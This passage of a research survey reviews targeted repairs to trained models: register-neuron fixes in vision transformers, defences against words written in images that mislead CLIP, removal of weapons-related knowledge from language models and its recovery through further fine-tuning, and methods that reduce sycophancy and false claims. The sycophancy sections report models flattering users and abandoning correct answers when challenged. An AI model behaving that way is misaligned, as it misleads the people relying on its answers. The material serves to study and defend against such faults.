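The benefit depends on the model and the task. In OpenCLIP, the repair made attention maps follow the outlines of objects more closely, but object discovery barely changed, from 30.8 to 30.9 per cent on VOC 2007. Darcet and colleagues' OpenCLIP, retrained with registers, did slightly worse than the version without them, so the small gain isn't a weakness of the neuron-level method in particular. Jiang and colleagues also repaired the image encoder of a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures. The attention maps became cleaner, but the model's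 average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2.

*Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (2025) adds registers to an existing model without full retraining. It uses brief further training in which the original model acts as the teacher, so no labels are needed. Jiang and colleagues compared their repair with full retraining but not with this briefer training.

### Later tests of the repair

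*Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best independent test. They trained an image generator on the output of SigLIP 2, a widely used image encoder that has no released version with registers. Moving the outliers to a blank token in the encoder improved the generator's FID from 5.89 to 4.63. A simpler method, which left the outlier patches out of the generator's training objective, worsened FID slightly, to 6.06. In a larger version of the encoder, the outliers formed two separate groups, and the repair removed only one, improving FID from 7.04 to 6.66. A second search for neurons brought it to 6.48.

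The method carries over to other models, but it may need adjusting. In *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that someone has to choose the layers and settings by hand for each architecture. They automated part of this choice and used the resulting tokens to guide a different image generator, but its FID improved only from 20.5 to 20.1.

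Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the earlier work on trained registers. They confirmed that registers clean up DINOv2's attention maps and slightly improve its accuracy. But they also found outliers in small models, where Darcet and colleagues had not expected them, and found that attention maps can be distorted without outliers. In the large version of DINOv2, for example, they saw the distortion but no matching outliers in the last layer. Jiang and colleagues had noticed that the longest vectors in this model shrink in the last layer, so they had looked for outliers one layer earlier. The shrinking may explain why Baxevanakis and colleagues saw no matching outliers, and someone who checks only the last layer could miss the fault.

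A more fundamental objection is that the outliers are only a symptom. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) argue that models trained only on labels or captions for whole images learn to spread information about the main object into the background. They tested this by checking whether the patch most similar to the summary token lay inside a box around the object. The patch was inside the box for 42.7 per cent of images in an ordinary vision transformer and 68.4 per cent in an older type of network without attention. Trained registers removed the outliers, but the transformer's score fell slightly, to 41.5 per cent, and OpenCLIP's fell from 39.8 to 37.6 per cent.

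Shi and colleagues instead changed how the model forms its summary during training, using only the patches whose activity looks most stable. This raised the scores to 55.1 and 50.1 per cent and removed the outliers. They tested trained registers rather than Jiang and colleagues' repair, but the repair imitates trained registers, so it probably has the same limit. The repair removes the outliers and helps with tasks that they disrupt, such as object discovery in DINOv2, but it doesn't make the model base its summary on the object.

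### Words that mislead CLIP

CLIP labels an image by finding the text that matches it best, and a word written in the image can override everything else in it. If a banana has a note on it with the word "firearm", CLIP may label the picture a firearm.

Jiang and colleagues used register neurons against this kind of attack. They located the writing with text-recognition software and moved the outliers onto those patches, which erased their content. Attacks then succeeded 7.5 per cent of the time, down from 50.5 per cent. But painting over the same area with its average colour lowered the rate to 7.6 per cent, so acting on the neurons had no real advantage.

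In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) disabled the attention heads through which written words affect the summary token. A head is much larger than a neuron and can write a different vector each time, so *Dyslexify* tests repairing a model by first locating the parts responsible for a fault, but not at the level of neurons.

The researchers added words to 10,000 photographs and ranked the attention heads by how much of their attention to the image patches fell on the words. Starting at the top of the ranking, they stopped each head from writing to the summary token and kept the change only if it improved accuracy on images with misleading words. The search ended when accuracy on ordinary images had fallen by one percentage point or ten heads in a row had brought no improvement. Across five sizes of OpenCLIP, the search disabled between 4.5 and 10.1 per cent of heads. Because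 the heads were selected partly by trial and error, a search through them in random order would be a useful control.

On RTA-100, a set of photographs with handwritten notes, accuracy rose by 12 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. The next table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of Dyslexify and two other methods on the second-smallest model. Defense-Prefix trains one extra token and adds it to the text of every label. Blurring uses text-recognition software to find words in the image and blur them before the image goes to CLIP.

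| Images | No defence | Defense-Prefix | Blurring | Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten notes, RTA-100 | 54.4 | 62.2 | – | 71.0 |
| Handwritten notes, Disentangling | 50.6 | 82.8 | – | 60.6 |
| Handwritten notes, PAINT | 61.8 | 71.8 | – | 76.4 |
| Words added by computer | 51.9 | – | 75.1 | 72.2 |
| Ordinary ImageNet-100 | 79.8 | 81.7 | 79.5 | 79.5 |
| Ordinary food | 90.5 | 89.8 | – | 89.3 |
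| Ordinary aircraft | 36.4 | 32.9 | – | 34.6 |

Dyslexify beat Defense-Prefix on two of the three sets of handwritten notes, including by far the largest, but did much worse on the third. Blurring beat Dyslexify on computer-added words at all five model sizes, by between 1.7 and 10.8 points, and combining the two was rarely better than blurring alone. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that blurring is a strong baseline but note that it requires running text recognition on every image, while Dyslexify adds no work once someone has found the heads. That search took about six and a half hours for the model in the table, roughly as long as training Defense-Prefix. The blurring test didn't include handwritten notes, which text-recognition software might miss more often.

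Dyslexify's main side effect is that the model can no longer read well. When the model in the table had to pick the word shown in a picture from a short list, its accuracy fell from 65.8 to 35.5 per cent. Hufe and colleagues recommend the method only where being misled by text is a greater risk than being unable to read it, as with a CLIP model that classifies skin lesions. On one set of melanoma images, added words lowered that model's accuracy from 84.1 to 62.1 per cent, and Dyslexify restored it to 81.4. On another set, with seven possible diagnoses, it recovered less than a third of the loss. The defence may also fail in vision-language models, because many of them use the patch tokens directly and can still detect the words.

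### What these faults share

These repairs were possible because the faults have a narrow cause, but their side effects depend on what else the units do. Jiang and colleagues suggest that register neurons don't represent anything in the image, which may be why moving their activity did so little harm. Dyslexify disables heads that also have a useful function, so the model loses that function along with the fault.

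Success was also easier to measure than it is for toxicity or bias. Researchers can count the outliers, or add a word to a picture and see whether the label changes. But Shi and colleagues' results show that a clear measure can make a repair look more complete than it is.

The register repair is valuable largely because retraining a large vision model is expensive. Dyslexify had no such advantage, since blurring the words worked better, much as deleting gendered words was enough to repair a text classifier that relied on them. Even for registers, the advantage applies only to existing models, because a developer training a new one can include registers from the start. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) describes an industrial vision model trained this way, with gains of 0.3 per cent in accuracy on images and 0.8 per cent on video. The neuron-level repair is most useful for models such as SigLIP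 2, which many people already use and which has no built-in registers.

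## Removing dangerous knowledge

Unlearning aims to remove something a model does well, whereas the repairs discussed so far correct something it does badly. For example, a developer may want to release a model that can answer biology questions but can't help anyone make a biological weapon. The knowledge needed to make a weapon overlaps with general biology, so it is hard to remove one without damaging the other.

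The usual test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, each with four options. After the hazardous knowledge is removed, a model should score about 25 per cent, the same as guessing, and its score on MMLU should not change. Researchers still use both scores, for example in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026).

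The main training-based method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), also from Li and colleagues. It fine-tunes a few layers so that hazardous text produces activity in a random direction, while a second term in the training objective keeps activity on ordinary text as it was. RMU needs examples of both kinds of text, but it doesn't require finding particular neurons or features.

### Holding features at negative values

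In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to do the same with autoencoder features in two Gemma models of about 2 billion parameters. They discarded features active on more than about 1 per cent of Wikipedia tokens, ranked the rest by how often they were active on text related to bioweapons, and kept the top 10, 20 or 50. Whenever one of these features became active, they set it to a fixed negative value.

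Setting the features to zero didn't work. The researchers tested one feature, which responded to text about natural selection and adaptation, on a question about antibiotic resistance in captive bats. With the feature at zero, the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99. The answer changed only when they held the feature between about −10 and −20, and at −20 the model was just as confident in a wrong answer.

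If a feature has activation f and direction d, ablating it subtracts fd from the layer's activity, while holding it at −c subtracts (f + c)d. With f = 2 and c = 20, ablation subtracts 2d and the negative value subtracts 22d. Holding the feature at a negative value therefore does far more than remove its contribution, because it pushes the activity to a state that the feature never produces by itself. Farrell and colleagues say it is unclear whether an edit should destroy the old knowledge or replace it with a different answer.

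On Gemma 2 2B, intervening on 10 to 20 features removed a large part of the tested knowledge, about as much as RMU did. It damaged the model's answers about history, geography, computer science and ageing more than RMU did, but disturbed its predictions on general web text less. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either autoencoders or the way researchers intervene on them would have to improve before the method could compete with fine-tuning.

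Farrell and colleagues' controls gave mixed results on what the chosen features contributed. When they held randomly chosen features at negative values on the bat question, some had no effect and others changed the answer but did a lot of damage elsewhere. In a second control, they used the chosen features only as triggers and pushed the activity along the directions of random features. On Gemma 2 2B, this removed much less knowledge and did more damage. On the older Gemma 2B, the random directions worked just as well, so there the chosen features had only served to detect biology. RMU may work partly in this way too, since the paper cites an analysis suggesting that RMU detects hazardous prompts and then overwhelms the residual stream with a large vector.

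### Acting only on suspicious prompts

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) argued in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* that the side effects occur because the earlier method acts on any token where a chosen feature is active, whatever the rest of the prompt is about. Their dynamic guardrails change that method in two ways.

First, they score each feature by its average squared activation, which gives more weight to strong responses than counting active tokens does. They keep features that score much higher on hazardous text than on ordinary text.

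The second change is a gate that looks at the whole prompt. For a prompt x, it calculates

ρ(x) = tokens on which at least one chosen feature is active / all tokens in x.

The method intervenes only if ρ(x) is above a threshold, which the researchers set so that about 5 per cent of ordinary texts exceed it. Suppose the threshold is 0.2. A 40-token question with chosen features active on 14 tokens has a ρ of 0.35, so the method holds the features at a negative value throughout. A history question of the same length with chosen features active on one token has a ρ of 0.025, so the model answers it normally.

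Muhamed and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B on the 522 biology questions that it answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options, so the untreated model scores 100 per cent. The guardrails lowered its score to 29.6 per cent, compared with 50.0 for RMU and 59.2 for the earlier feature method. For each method, the researchers picked the settings that removed the most knowledge while keeping at least 99 per cent of the score on selected MMLU questions. Better feature selection lowered the WMDP score by 8 per cent on average at equal strength, and the gate prevented most of the side effects.

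This is a large improvement, but the gate is effectively a prompt classifier. A developer could instead have the model refuse every prompt the gate flags, and a probe might flag the same prompts without an autoencoder. The six methods in the comparison had no gate, so the comparison doesn't show that features are needed. The MMLU questions also included no biology, so they could not have revealed damage to harmless biology knowledge. A separate test on the Harry Potter books is more reassuring about closely related knowledge. The model's knowledge of the books fell by 95 per cent, while its answers about material from a fan encyclopedia improved slightly.

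Features had one clear advantage over RMU, which was that they required no hazardous text. The researchers searched public descriptions of features for "biology" and took 20 of the results. The guardrails still beat RMU and the earlier feature method, although the researchers had tried several thresholds to find a good one.

### Writing the change into the weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without the guardrails. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, therefore used features to guide fine-tuning, so that the change would stay in the model. Their method first selects features that are active more often, and more strongly, on hazardous text than on harmless text from the same field. It then trains a LoRA add-on to minimise

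α × (activity of the chosen features on hazardous text) + β × (change in the model's activity on harmless text) + γ × (change in its activity on 20 fluent sentences about the subject).

The constants α, β and γ balance forgetting against the two kinds of protection. Features are selected automatically, which helped find at least two that someone choosing by label would probably have missed. One had a public label about flowers but also responded to text about viral replication. Another had a label about financial crises but also responded to text about poisoning and terrorism.

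*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik et al., 2025) introduces PISCES, a method that edits a model's weights without fine-tuning. PISCES uses an autoencoder trained on the output of an MLP block. The block's output is a weighted sum of its neurons' output vectors, so the autoencoder can also split a single neuron's output vector into features. PISCES works in four steps.

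1. It finds features that make words connected with the concept more or less likely, and a person checks the list.
2. It runs every neuron's output vector through the autoencoder and selects the neurons in which one of these features is strong.
3. It sets the feature to a negative value in those vectors and leaves the other features as they were.
4. It rebuilds the vectors and puts them back into the model.

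The method leaves most neurons unchanged because the autoencoder never rebuilds a vector exactly, and many small errors would add up. It avoids the problem of polysemantic neurons by changing only one part of what each edited neuron writes.

The table compares these methods with RMU, with all scores in per cent. The three studies used different questions, so only rows within the same test are comparable. The first test uses the 522 questions described above. The second uses the half of the WMDP biology questions that the researchers had set aside for final testing, and measures related knowledge with school and college biology questions. The third covers eleven concepts, such as Harry Potter, golf and uranium, and gives each score as a percentage of the untreated model's score.

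| Test and model | Method | Knowledge to remove | Related knowledge | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 522 WMDP questions, Gemma 2 2B | None | 100 | – | 100 |
| | Features held negative | 59.2 | – | 99.0 |
| | RMU | 50.0 | – | 99.5 |
| | Dynamic guardrails | 29.6 | – | 99.3 |
| Half of WMDP biology, Gemma 2 2B | None | 55.3 | 55.3 | 46.3 |
| | RMU | 27.8 | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| | CRISP | 29.7 | 54.5 | 46.3 |
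| Half of WMDP biology, Llama 3.1 8B | None | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 |
| | RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 |
| | CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 |
| Eleven concepts, Gemma 2 2B | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 |
| | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 |
| Eleven concepts, Llama 3.1 8B | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 |
| | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 |

CRISP mainly improved on RMU by keeping about six points more of the harmless biology on both models. The models treated with CRISP also wrote more fluently about the subject. Its lead was smaller on the cybersecurity questions. Ashuach and colleagues tried 200 settings for every method, so RMU got as much tuning as CRISP. But CRISP's objective, unlike RMU's, includes a term that protects fluent writing about the subject. Without a run of CRISP on randomly chosen features, we can't tell how much of the gain came from finding the right ones.

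PISCES clearly beat RMU on Gemma, but the two were practically equal on Llama. On Gemma, MEMIT, the method for editing thousands of facts, removed nearly as much knowledge of the concepts as PISCES did but kept only 38 per cent of the model's knowledge of similar ones.

PISCES depends on the autoencoder having a clear feature for the concept. It worked best on subjects such as golf and baseball, which had such features, and less well on uranium, which didn't. Uranium is the closest of these examples to dangerous knowledge, so the result is discouraging.

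A later comparison suggests that neither feature-based method reliably beats RMU. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) tested CRISP and RMU on 18 concepts with multiple-choice questions. On Gemma 2 2B, CRISP lowered accuracy on the targeted concept from 73.3 to 32.9 per cent, while RMU lowered it only to 43.4. On Llama 3.1 8B, RMU lowered accuracy to 22.8 per cent, compared with 36.9 for CRISP, and kept slightly more knowledge of similar subjects. The paper leaves PISCES, which Suslik and Geva had helped develop, out of the main comparison because it did poorly on multiple-choice questions. PISCES is better at stopping a model from writing about a concept than at stopping it from recognising the right answer in a list. Since WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions, PISCES might do much worse there than on its original test.

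None of these studies compared its method with a prompt telling the model not to discuss the subject. A prompt can't protect a model whose weights are public, but the guardrails also work only while the developer controls how the model runs, so a prompt would be an obvious alternative to them.

### Does it matter which weights change?

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* whether finding the right parameters helps with unlearning at all. They tried to make two models forget a tenth of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors.

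The researchers first tested three existing localisation methods, each of which ranked the neurons' output vectors by how closely they seemed tied to the facts. To make the model forget those facts, they trained only the top 10 per cent of vectors. For comparison, they trained a random 10 per cent instead. They measured forgetting when the model's general performance had dropped to 95 per cent of its original level. On Llama 3.1 8B, the random vectors scored −14.9 and the chosen ones between −16.0 and −16.8, where higher is better and the untreated model scores −20.4. The random vectors also scored better on the second model, OLMo 2 7B.

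These localisation methods may simply have picked the wrong vectors. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues planted the facts in a known place.

1. They trained a model on the facts it was supposed to keep, changing any of its weights.
2. They trained it on the facts it was supposed to forget, changing only a randomly chosen 10 per cent of the output vectors.
3. They made it forget those facts by training either the same vectors or a different random 10 per cent.

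Knowing the true location did not significantly improve the results of any of four unlearning methods, including RMU, on either model. In a further experiment, the researchers trained the vectors to reproduce the MLP outputs of the model from the first step, which had never seen the unwanted facts. Training the wrong vectors worked about as well as training the right ones. Information stored in one place can evidently be overridden from another, as Hase and colleagues had found when they edited facts at layers other than those identified by causal tracing.

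Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *LACUNA* and reached a more favourable conclusion about localisation. They planted personal details of invented people in chosen weights of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own 5 per cent of the weights. The task was to make each model forget three of the groups. Ordinary text in the same training could change any weight, which makes the setup closer to how a real model learns.

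They then checked whether existing unlearning methods changed the right weights, using an AUROC score for which 0.5 means that a method changes the right weights no more than any others. In the main test, which used email addresses and the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored only 0.515, although it was very good at stopping the model from revealing the addresses. A very simple training method that was given the true location of this information scored 0.915, removed slightly more than SimNPO did, and did less damage to other knowledge. The email addresses were also less likely to come back after further training. Numeric details, such as phone numbers, were equally likely to come back with either method.

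The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Lee and colleagues used the same method to train either the right weights or random ones, so their result isolates the effect of location. But they measured only how much the model forgot and retained immediately after unlearning. Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether the knowledge returned, but they compared their simple method with other methods rather than with the same method applied to random weights. Location may therefore matter little for making a model stop answering but more for making the change last.

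*Robust Knowledge Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations* reports that training only the components involved in recalling facts made unlearning more robust than training without localisation. The later version, *Mechanistic Unlearning*, finds that robustness depends greatly on how researchers locate the components. A lasting repair would therefore need the right kind of localisation, but Boglioni and colleagues found that the existing methods they tested miss the right weights almost entirely.

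### Whether the knowledge returns

A low test score can mean that the knowledge is gone or only that the model no longer uses it. Researchers check which is true by training the model a little further on related text that doesn't contain the answers. If the model starts answering correctly again, the knowledge was still there.

Much of the removed knowledge comes back with both kinds of method. In the 2026 comparison by Suslik and colleagues, Llama's accuracy on the removed concepts was 84 per cent before unlearning, and it returned to 70 per cent after RMU and 76 per cent after CRISP. Gemma's accuracy was originally 73 per cent and ended at about 55 per cent with both methods. CRISP's use of features therefore didn't make its changes more durable.

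PISCES did better in its own tests. Further training restored Llama to 65 per cent of its original accuracy after PISCES and 93 per cent after RMU. On Gemma, the figures were 52 and 79 per cent, but MEMIT, which doesn't use features, did as well as PISCES. Muhamed and colleagues report that their guardrails also held up longer than RMU, though the protection still weakened gradually. They say the guardrails lasted longer because the features kept responding to the same subjects while the weights changed.

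Suslik and colleagues think that part of the problem is the vectors that represent each token before the model's first layer. Most unlearning methods don't edit these vectors, even though the vectors already carry some knowledge about a word. The researchers' addition, EMBER, splits the vectors into features shared by small groups of tokens and subtracts the features linked to the unwanted concept. It changes the vectors of at most 174 tokens per concept. After the researchers used EMBER and edits to the MLP blocks to remove Harry Potter from Gemma, the model could still answer a question about Prince Harry.

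Adding EMBER lowered Llama's accuracy after further training from 70 to 47 per cent for RMU and from 76 to 52 per cent for CRISP. A version that also used features to edit the MLP blocks lowered it to 35 per cent. As a control, the researchers changed the same tokens by random amounts scaled to EMBER's changes. EMBER alone lowered Llama's accuracy on the concepts to 45.8 per cent, while the random changes left it at 76.9 per cent, which is good evidence that the features themselves mattered. The tests covered subjects such as Harry Potter, heroin and the Second World War, but not WMDP.

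### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can avoid the problem by removing hazardous text before training. The model then never learns the material, so there is nothing to locate or recover. Lee and colleagues used a model that had never seen the unwanted facts as their gold standard for unlearning. Boglioni and colleagues call filtering and retraining the most straightforward way to remove private data, but say it is too expensive for a model that already exists.

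A developer has to train a new model anyway, so the extra work is mainly sorting the data. A filter that removes too much will also weaken the model's knowledge of ordinary biology. The studies of the guardrails and CRISP didn't include a model trained on filtered data, so they can't show how much useful biology either approach would preserve compared with filtering.

Boglioni and colleagues suggest another option for developers who need to train on sensitive material: they could confine what the model learns from it to designated weights from the start. The researchers had to do this to build their test, and it meant that even a very simple unlearning method could be applied to the right weights.

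## Reducing flattery and invented facts

A model that flatters its users often has the right knowledge but changes its answer when they challenge it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, challenged Llama 2 13B Chat's answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model wrongly admitted a mistake on 99.9 per cent of questions, and on 81.1 per cent it changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

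Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. One likely cause is training on human ratings, because raters tend to favour answers that agree with them. A fix doesn't have to teach the model new facts, so it could in principle be small.

### Training only the responsible attention heads

Chen and colleagues looked for the attention heads that cause a model to apologise when a user challenges its answer. They ran the model on a challenge and on a nearly identical message in which the user agreed with the answer. Then, one head at a time, they replaced the head's output in the first run with its output from the second, and measured how far the model's preference shifted from apologising to keeping its answer. Only about 4 per cent of heads made a noticeable difference. As they set more of these heads to their average output, the share of replies with an apology fell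 from 100 to 18 per cent.

Their fix, pinpoint tuning, fine-tunes only these heads. They report that it reduced sycophancy at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model worse at arithmetic and coding, while pinpoint tuning did little harm. But pinpoint tuning may have smaller side effects simply because it changes fewer weights. Fine-tuning the same number of randomly chosen heads would test this.

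### A few bad neurons

In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach with smaller units in two Gemma 2 models. Their method has five steps.

1. They had Gemini, Google's commercial model, answer ordinary questions with and without a false belief added to the prompt. In one example, the prompt claims that a panel of experts has identified the artists of Die Brücke as Impressionists. The sycophantic answer agrees, although the group was Expressionist.
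2. They used autoencoders to split the activity of selected MLP blocks into features, then trained a probe on those features to tell sycophantic answers from the others.
3. They converted the probe's weights into scores. If the probe gives feature j the weight wⱼ, and dⱼ is the feature's direction, the scores for a layer are w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …
4. They selected the coordinates with the largest scores, positive or negative, until these made up 20 per cent of the total. This took 3.2 per cent of coordinates in the smaller model and 2.8 per cent in the larger one.
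5. They fine-tuned only the weights attached to those coordinates, using sycophantic prompts paired with honest answers. A penalty discouraged the model from drifting away from its original outputs.

Suppose two features have directions (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), and the probe gives them weights of 2 and −1. The scores are (1.6, 0.6, −0.8), and their absolute values add up to 3. The largest, 1.6, is already more than 20 per cent of that total, so only the first coordinate is selected.

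Each coordinate of the vector that enters the MLP block gets a score, so the "neurons" in the paper's title are these coordinates, not the more numerous neurons inside the block. The third step also loses much of the autoencoder's benefit, because many features share each coordinate and training a coordinate can affect concepts unrelated to sycophancy.

The table shows the percentage of cases in which the models chose the answer that matched the user's stated view over the alternative. The questions concern politics, philosophy and research on language processing.

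| Model | Method | Language research | Politics | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 91 | 50 | 90 |
| | Fine-tuning on other data | 49 | 49 | 80 |
| | Pinpoint tuning | 90 | 50 | 90 |
| | Units chosen from raw activity | 50 | 86 | 54 |
| | Units chosen from features | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 99 | 74 | 99 |
| | Fine-tuning on other data | 99 | 75 | 99 |
| | Pinpoint tuning | 99 | 74 | 99 |
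| | Units chosen from raw activity | 80 | 92 | 70 |
| | Units chosen from features | 83 | 86 | 61 |

In the smaller model, sycophancy seems to disappear on two tests but rises from 50 to 80 per cent on the third, politics, which O'Brien and colleagues nevertheless list among the tests where their method reduced it. The two improvements are also hard to interpret, because a model might score 50 per cent either by ignoring the user's opinion and judging each question on its merits or by guessing. The larger model's results are more informative because they stay well above 50 per cent, and they follow the same pattern, with sycophancy falling on two tests and rising on one.

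O'Brien and colleagues also used Syco-Bench, which has four tests of how far a model defers to its user. After the repair, the smaller model was less likely to mirror the user's position but did slightly worse on the other three tests. The larger model improved on three tests but became more willing to accept delusional statements, and its score on that test rose from 3.00 to 3.43.

Choosing units from raw activity, without an autoencoder, gave similar results. It did better than choosing them by autoencoder features on three of the four Syco-Bench tests in the larger model and worse on three in the smaller one, so the autoencoder had no consistent benefit.

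O'Brien and colleagues didn't compare their method with a prompt, with training randomly chosen units, or with full fine-tuning or LoRA on the same data. The fine-tuning in the table used different examples, so it can't show what the choice of units added. They present the method as a precise alternative to training the whole model, but they didn't test general ability, so its precision is unknown. They warn that training so few units can easily go too far and make the model forget other things.

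Pinpoint tuning had almost no effect on the three tests in the table, although it lowered all four Syco-Bench scores in the larger model. Its training examples were challenges to factual answers, while the tests in the table measure deference to stated opinions. The results mainly suggest that a fix for one kind of sycophancy may not work on every other kind.

### Comparing repairs on the same pairs of answers

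*HeadEdit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison with training, although it didn't test individual neurons. The researchers gave models a false hint or challenged a correct answer, and measured how often the models didn't follow the user's false belief. The table shows the results as percentages.

| Method | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8 | 25.9 | 48.2 |
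| Steering selected attention heads | 42.1 | 25.9 | 45.1 |
| Adding a difference of averages | 45.7 | 27.2 | 47.6 |
| HeadEdit | 47.1 | 31.5 | 51.8 |
| DPO with LoRA | 54.3 | 32.7 | 62.8 |

HeadEdit changes the model's final state h, just before the model turns it into scores for possible next words. The researchers find a few directions along which the states for good and bad answers differ most, and make these the columns of a matrix V. They then replace h with h − αVVᵀh, where α sets the strength. An α of 1 removes the part of h that lies along these directions, and a larger α reverses it.

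Training with DPO on the same pairs of answers worked best on all three models. Steering selected heads never did as well as adding a dense direction, so locating particular parts of the model brought no benefit in this test. Access to the model's activity was still useful after training for two of the models. When He and colleagues applied HeadEdit to the DPO models without retuning it, resistance to sycophancy rose to 59.8 per cent in Qwen and 40.7 per cent in Gemma, but fell to 59.8 per cent in Llama. They didn't compare these methods with a prompt telling the model to stand by correct answers.

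### Doubling the activity of ten neurons

The most striking result for single neurons comes from Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*. They wanted to make models correct false claims such as "The capital of France is London, right?" For each question, they ran the model once with a false claim and once with a true one. They then scored every MLP neuron by

(vᵢ · d) × (change in mᵢ between the two runs),

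where mᵢ is the neuron's activation and vᵢ its output vector, as before. The direction d is the model's vector for "No" minus its vector for "Yes". If vᵢ · d is 0.5 and the activation changes from 1 to 3, the neuron scores 1. A neuron that responds strongly but barely affects the choice between "Yes" and "No" gets a low score, which avoids the main problem with ranking neurons by activity alone.

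The researchers doubled the output of the top ten of Qwen3 4B's roughly 350,000 neurons. On 50 new prompts, the model's correction rate rose from 44 to 72 per cent. On 200 prompts based on TruthfulQA, a collection of common misconceptions, it rose from 49 to 63 per cent. The smaller Qwen3.5 2B improved from 52 to 88 per cent on the same 200 prompts. Multiplying the neurons' output by five made the text less coherent.

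These are large gains for such a small change, but each of these prompts contains a false claim. The researchers chose the neurons for their effect on "No" versus "Yes", and a model that had merely become more inclined to say "No" would also score higher. Ruling this out would require a test with true claims.

A second set of experiments suggests another risk. Qwen3.5 2B abandoned 11 of 30 correct answers when a user challenged them. After the researchers ablated 20 neurons, it abandoned none. But ablating ten neurons also lowered the rate at which the model corrected users on the 200 prompts from 51.5 per cent to zero. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons make the model doubt what it has just read. This helps when the user is wrong, but does harm when the model doubts its own correct answer. If so, doubling these neurons could make the model give in more easily when challenged.

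The neurons also seem to control the start of an answer rather than the model's knowledge. With ten of them ablated, the model first agreed that London was the capital of France, then stated that London is in the United Kingdom and the French capital is Paris.

Liu and colleagues used good random controls in a related experiment on refusals. Ablating 50 chosen neurons reduced the model's preference for refusing by 64 per cent, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2 per cent. In the doubling experiment, their main comparison is only with the unmodified model. A sentence asking the model to check the user's claims before answering might work as well and would be much easier to try.

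### Using probes to reward corrections

When a user disputes a well-known fact, it is easy to tell whether the model should give way. Invented facts, or hallucinations, are harder to deal with because someone has to check every claim. In tests by Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, Gemma 3 12B made about 64 checkable claims per answer, about 17.5 of them false. Checking that many claims with web searches throughout training would be very expensive.

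Prasad and colleagues therefore trained probes to imitate an outside judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, which labelled about 5 million claims from Gemma's answers. One probe detects claims from Gemma's activity, and another detects false ones. When they flag a claim, Gemma must keep, correct or retract it. Two more probes estimate whether a correction or retraction is good, and their scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

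The probes in *Features as Rewards* read the whole activity of one or two layers, not individual neurons or autoencoder features as the title might suggest. The probe that finds claims is a small four-layer transformer. The method tests whether a model's internal activity can supply a useful training signal, but not whether splitting that activity into units is necessary.

The main result is a 58 per cent reduction in false claims when the trained model is used with the probes. Most of that reduction disappears without the probes. The next table shows the effects of the model and the probes separately.

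| Reduction in false claims | Model writes alone | Probes interrupt as it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | about 31% |
| Trained model | 10% | 58% |

Training alone reduced false claims per answer from about 17.5 to 15.8. Adding the probes to the original model, with no training, reduced false claims much more. But training made the probes considerably more useful, because the model learned to respond better when they interrupted it.

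Of the 58 per cent, 10 points come from the trained model making fewer false claims, and 13 from corrections and retractions of claims it had already made. The other 35 come from the model making fewer false claims in the rest of the answer once these corrections are in the text. Prasad and colleagues suggest that the corrections prevent later claims from building on earlier errors and may make the model more careful in general. Inserting the corrections reduced later errors by 24.9 per cent even in the original model.

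Most successful interventions withdrew a claim instead of correcting it. Of the false claims that the probes caught, the system corrected 22 per cent and properly retracted 36 per cent. The probes also raised about 0.9 false alarms per answer. The original model kept its claim in more than a third of these cases, but the trained model almost always changed or withdrew the true claim, probably because keeping a claim received no reward. The 58 per cent already accounts for these new errors.

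Other side effects were small. The trained model's MMLU score fell from 69.2 to 67.2 per cent, while its scores on nine other benchmarks changed by one point or less. The inserted corrections disrupted the text in about 3 per cent of answers. For instance, when asked about a real court case, the model wrongly said it had never heard of it, then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had said.

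### Probes compared with other judges

Using the probes to compute rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. The $3,800 excludes the labelling that the probes depended on, in which Gemini labelled the 5 million claims and about 660,000 attempted corrections and retractions. The saving therefore grows as developers use the same probes for more training.

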